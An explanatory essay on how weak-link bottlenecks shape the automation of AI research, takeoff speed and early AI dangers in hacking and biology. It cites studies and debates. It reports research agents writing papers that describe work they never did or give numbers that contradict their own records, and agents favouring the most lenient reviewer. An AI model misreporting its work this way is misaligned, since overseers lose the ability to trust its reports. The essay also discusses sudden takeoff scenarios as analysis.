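Outside mathematics, researchers can often make part of a project checkable even if they can't check the whole. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that had produced them. The agents checked work reliably when they could run the code, but they had few new ideas.

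A ledger of this kind addresses a common failure. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to work by scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. Automatic comparison with the records could catch many of these errors. But none of the papers met all the conditions the scientists had set for a useful follow-up, and accurate numbers alone would not have changed that, since a study can pass a check on every part and still answer the wrong question.

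Tools can replace a weak skill altogether when someone can specify the step exactly. An AI that is bad at long multiplication can run a calculator program, and one that makes mistakes in proofs can check them with Lean. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers. In this case, AI's skill at writing code makes up for people's difficulty finding their own errors.

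But AI also has to know when to use a tool and how much to trust it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents several AI reviewing tools and a live record of their spending. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Both also finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although they had been encouraged to spend the rest and their papers did not meet their own standard.

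### Leaving the weak step to people

A person can do a step that no tool can. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility for it. This makes good use of AI's strengths, but human time then limits how much useful work gets done.

Catalini and colleagues argue that verification, not intelligence, will become the main constraint on growth. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating work, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They divide work into four kinds:

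| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe to hand to machines | Tempting to use without checking |
| Hard to automate | Remains human work | Remains human work based on tacit knowledge |

They worry most about the top right cell. A firm that uses unverified work keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. Human checking may also become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing simpler versions of it as juniors, so automating junior jobs reduces the future supply of experts. Current experts also provide the data used to train the AI systems that replace them.

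The argument is theoretical, and mathematics is a partial counterexample. Verification with Lean takes less work as AI gets better at writing formal proofs, so the effort of checking need not depend on how fast people can read. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both may share blind spots. That warning applies less to Lean, which follows fixed rules, than to an AI reviewer that judges whether a paper is interesting.

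Even an imperfect AI reviewer can help a human expert find more good papers in the same amount of time. If agents write 100 papers a week, ten of them good, an expert who can read ten a week finds one good paper on average. An AI reviewer that rejects 80% of the bad papers and none of the good ones leaves 28, and the expert then finds an average of 3.6 good papers a week. If the AI reviewer rejected good and bad papers at the same rate, the expert would still find only one. Having agents write 1,000 papers instead of 100 wouldn't help in either case.

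### Removing the weak step

Changing the work may be easier than improving the weak step. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the prediction that AI will quickly cure most diseases. A common reply is that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck, then ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators could change their procedures.

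An AI lab that is bad at predicting which ideas will work can instead test every plausible one on small models. This helps only if the lab has compute to spare and the results on small models also hold for large ones. Likewise, a simulated drug trial removes the slow step of testing in people only if the simulation accurately predicts how patients will respond. Otherwise the delay comes later, when the drug fails in people.

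Redesign can also take longer than automation. AI can start writing code on the day a lab installs it, whereas new rules for drug trials require agreement among regulators, companies and doctors. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. Change could be much faster inside an AI lab, where there are fewer people to persuade.

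### Training the missing skill

Training can remove a weakness, whereas the methods described so far work around it. AI that programs well can build practice problems, generate data and write the programs that grade each attempt, all of which developers can use to train the next model. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

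Reinforcement learning also needs a verifier. A flawed verifier may do more harm here than in ordinary retries, because training teaches the model to produce whatever the verifier accepts. Training also needs some successes to reward. If AI never produces a good research plan, training has nothing to reinforce, even with a perfect verifier, though partial credit or easier problems may get it started.

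Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could already do and judge open-ended research. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of AI use for each, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but both of the resulting papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

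The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards. More attempts of this kind would have helped little, because each revision kept the same weak design.

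Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case its judgments could help train it to produce better research. But the reviewer saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A test of whether its judgment is useful would have to include good papers. The experiment also covered just two research questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures.

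### How much of AI research has a cheap verifier?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Retries and training can make up for many weaknesses if AI research consists mostly of easily verified tasks. If it depends on open-ended ones, more AI labor may just produce more work for people to check.

Kirgis and colleagues list many research tasks with automatic verifiers, such as reproducing published results, winning data science competitions and training small models to answer questions. They don't know how much of the work at leading labs resembles these tasks. The six phases of research in Epoch AI's taxonomy suggest a rough answer:

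| Phase | What can check it | Cost of a reliable check |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to work on | Results, often months later | Very high |
| Designing ideas | Small experiments, then large ones | Low to very high |
| Building code and datasets | Automated tests and sample inspection | Usually low |
| Running training and evaluations | Logs and scores | Usually low |
| Analyzing results | Rerunning the code, then expert judgment | Low for numbers, higher for conclusions |
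| Communicating | Readers | Moderate |

Probably more than half of the hours in AI research go to work that can be checked with little time or compute, such as programming, debugging and running experiments. A much smaller share of the decisions that determine whether this work is useful can be checked that way. If such checks let AI take over 80% of research tasks and people kept the rest, unlimited AI labor could speed up research at most 25-fold at a σ of 0.5 and fivefold at a σ of 0.

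A verifier that is easy to run doesn't guarantee that AI can do the task, either, as METR's results for public algorithm contests suggest. In Owen and Bye's test, even newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training failed to match its results, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

Some of the most important checks in AI research are reliable but expensive, such as the training runs that show whether a method works on the largest models. Even if AI produced a thousand promising ideas, researchers could still afford only a few of these runs.

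## What does each view imply for the shape of takeoff and the timing of dangers?

If AI research depends on a few steps that AI can't yet speed up, takeoff should start later, but it could still be abrupt. While the last of these steps remains, AI's other abilities can keep improving with little visible effect, and output may then jump when AI masters that step.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 AI workers for every human worker, and the humans do whatever the AI can't. The table shows the lab's output under the formula from Tadepalli's model, with the output of the humans alone set to 1.

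| σ between tasks | People do 10% of tasks | People do 1% | People do none | Jump at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 0.3 | 27 | 720 | 10,000 | 14-fold |
| 0.61 | 315 | 7,800 | 10,000 | 1.3-fold |

A lower σ means less output before full automation and a bigger jump when it comes. At σ = 0, 99% of the AI workers have nothing to do until AI masters the last 1% of tasks, while at σ = 0.61 the lab gets most of the benefit before that point. The order of automation also matters. If AI masters the last 10% of tasks all at once, output jumps 1,000-fold at σ = 0 and still 32-fold at σ = 0.61.

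The jump also requires spare AI labor. If the AI workers were equivalent to only 100 times the human staff, automating the last 1% would add almost nothing at any of these values. A lab has little reason to buy chips for idle AI workers, but it could quickly reassign chips that had been serving customers.

### The last missing ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a case like this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom models AI progress with a simple ratio:

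rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance falls to a tenth, progress becomes 20 times as fast. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much of the rest of the system is ready. He thinks takeoff is more likely to last minutes to days, or months to years, than decades.

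The guide casts doubt on this part of the argument. A late insight of that kind is conceivable, but it rarely happens on a large scale and isn't special to intelligence. Bostrom also mentions that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet, but the guide raises the question of why developers wouldn't already have trained its weaker predecessors on that material. One reader replied that the predecessors might have been unable to read, but added that this leaves the question of why reading would appear so suddenly.

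Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who argued for an intelligence explosion in a 2013 paper, relies more on evidence from human evolution. Natural selection made fairly few genetic changes between our last common ancestor with chimpanzees and ourselves, yet only humans can build nuclear power plants. A small addition to a system that already has most of the parts may therefore improve many abilities at once.

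AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are now good at. Someone trying to produce engineers could probably have made somewhat worse ones much earlier, and AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make something useful.

Yudkowsky also points out that a feedback loop can switch abruptly from dying out to growing without limit, even if its parts improve smoothly. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor releases 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron starts a chain that dies out after about 1,000 in total. At 1.001 the chain grows without limit, but the number of neutrons takes almost 700 generations to double. That is a short time in a reactor, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but a very long time if each generation of AI takes a month.

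### Clumsy versions first

Paul Christiano replies that AI that does a task badly will arrive before AI that does it well, and that people will use the worse version. If a slightly worse AI has nearly as much impact as the finished one, most of the impact comes in steps before the finished one arrives. Christiano still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* as a revival of older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson.

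Hanson's argument starts from an imaginary company called UberTool. In their published debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky consider what it would take to believe that such a company was about to become productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson is skeptical because people have built tools that help improve tools before, without any explosion. Yudkowsky answers that the company would need something as important as the invention of brains.

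*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of why such loops are usually weak. Suppose Google makes web searches 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. The loop becomes strong when a company's products do most of its work.

AI Impacts considers a version of the last-ability argument based on uneven skills. A self-driving car can replace a driver only when it is good enough at every part of driving. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that people can often use the strong ability long before the machine is complete, as drivers did with computer navigation. But this doesn't work for every ability. A computer's fast reactions, for example, don't help a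 person who still has to steer. Similarly, a researcher can use code that AI has written, but still decides at human speed whether to approve the next experiment.

Investment should also make jumps smaller. If one missing ability holds back everything else, developers will spend heavily to get even a poor version of it. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets go faster than 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such guns would be much better but also much more expensive. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases, across all technologies, in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

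A sudden takeoff requires a low σ, plenty of spare AI labor and a last group of abilities that arrives quickly. A gradual takeoff requires either a σ high enough for partial automation to raise output substantially or steady improvement in the weakest abilities. Steady improvement is enough even at σ = 0, because output then follows the weakest ability.

Measurable weaknesses have mostly followed Christiano's pattern. AI's reading of analog clocks, for example, improved quickly but didn't jump from nothing to mastery. It is harder to tell whether research judgment follows the same pattern, because AI's experimental plans may be worth nothing to a lab until they are better than its staff's.

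Economic statistics may give little warning in either case. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay roughly on trend until very late, because regulation and slow adoption would keep intermediate AI from having much effect. Weak links in the economy would then hide how strong AI had become.

### The weakest contribution and the best one

A danger can arise before AI takes off across the whole economy, because some outcomes depend on one strong ability instead of the weakest. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, made this distinction for public goods, which benefit a whole community. Economists had usually assumed that individual contributions add up. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the amount the community gets equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when anyone's effort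 might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize.

In the CES function, σ = 0 gives the weakest-link rule and infinite σ gives simple addition. The best-shot rule, which counts only the strongest contribution, lies beyond that range. An AI that scores 90 on three abilities and 10 on a fourth is worth 10 in a job with a weakest-link rule and 90 in a job with a best-shot rule.

Defending a computer network is often a weakest-link problem, which makes attacking it a best-shot problem. If a network has 20 independent defenses and each holds 95% of the time, the probabilities multiply as in the O-ring model, so all 20 hold only 36% of the time. An attacker who needs just one to fail succeeds in the other 64% of cases.

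The rules also affect how much effort people make. Hirshleifer shows that voluntary contributions fall less far below the socially best level under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and further below it under the best-shot rule. In a best-shot case such as finding the flaws in a free software library, one skilled person can protect everyone who uses it, so each user is tempted to leave the job to somebody else.

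### Why risks may come before benefits

Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so damaging a single link can do great harm. He gives the example of a bad actor who could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Yet in the model he built with Tonetti, even infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2% at a σ of 0.5.

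The CES function shows the same asymmetry. With two inputs of equal weight and a σ of 0.5, increasing one input a hundredfold nearly doubles output, but cutting it to a hundredth reduces output by 98%. At a σ of 2, the same increase raises output 30-fold and the same cut reduces it by 70%. The harder it is to replace an input, the less output rises when that input grows and the more output falls when it shrinks.

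However, an attack also usually requires several steps to all succeed. Suppose each attempt has five steps, and an AI succeeds at each step half the time. One attempt has a 3% chance of working, but 100 independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. If the AI can't do one of the steps at all, every attempt fails. Jones's argument therefore applies most clearly when one strong ability covers every step of an attack, or when the attacker can supply the missing steps.

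How long such a period of early danger lasts depends on how uneven AI's abilities remain. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner expects them to stay extremely uneven, which would prolong the time when AI is dangerous in one field but of limited use in many others.

In a February 2026 talk, Jones recommended using the years before AI transforms the economy to prepare for it. He thinks it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US GDP, on safety. But if the risks come before the benefits, there is less time to prepare than growth forecasts imply.

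### Hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. AI was still far from being able to do every kind of cognitive work, but one strong ability was enough for Anthropic to treat the model as dangerous.

Hacking suits AI's strengths unusually well. Most of the work is digital, and attackers who have a copy of the target's software can easily test many attacks on it and see at once which succeed. Failed attempts on the copy don't alert anyone.

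Anthropic's decision shows what the company feared, but it doesn't show how much harm the model would have done. Harm seems to have grown more slowly than the ability to find vulnerabilities, since METR found that the number reported rose much faster than the number attackers are known to have exploited. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and attackers may still lack other things, such as a way to move stolen money. But a fix protects only the computers it is installed on, and an attacker may need only one computer without it.

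An early danger can also slow takeoff itself, as OpenAI's security restrictions in August held up experiments on its Astra models.

### Biology

Biology is a harder test for Jones's argument because some of the steps are physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) turned off.

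| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

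AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it finished cell culture about six days sooner. They estimate from all the tasks combined that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. We would expect progress on many steps without a clear gain in finished work if the process has weak links.

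It is less clear that practical skill was the weak link. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. But Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and more than half of the participants managed it even without AI.

In molecular cloning, part of the problem was that the AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones. An expert might have caught these mistakes, but the novices had no good way to check the answers. They therefore lacked accurate knowledge and a means of verifying it, as well as hands-on skill.

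Newer models could therefore change the result without any progress in robotics. Hong and colleagues mention specialized biology models, released since the trial, that make far fewer errors in analyzing sequences and writing protocols. General models have also improved. GPT-5 became available to participants only two weeks before the trial ended, and by April 2026 the best models had time horizons several times as long as GPT-5's. But time horizons measure software work, so they don't show how much better AI has become at guiding a novice through an experiment.

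If better models remove the errors in knowledge, practical skill becomes a more likely bottleneck for novices. Video guidance or laboratory automation could then ease that bottleneck. People running a real project would also need a laboratory and materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied, and would have to combine the tasks into one continuous process, which the trial didn't ask participants to do. But trained biologists already have the practical skill that novices lack, so a model that supplies only the missing knowledge could be enough for them.
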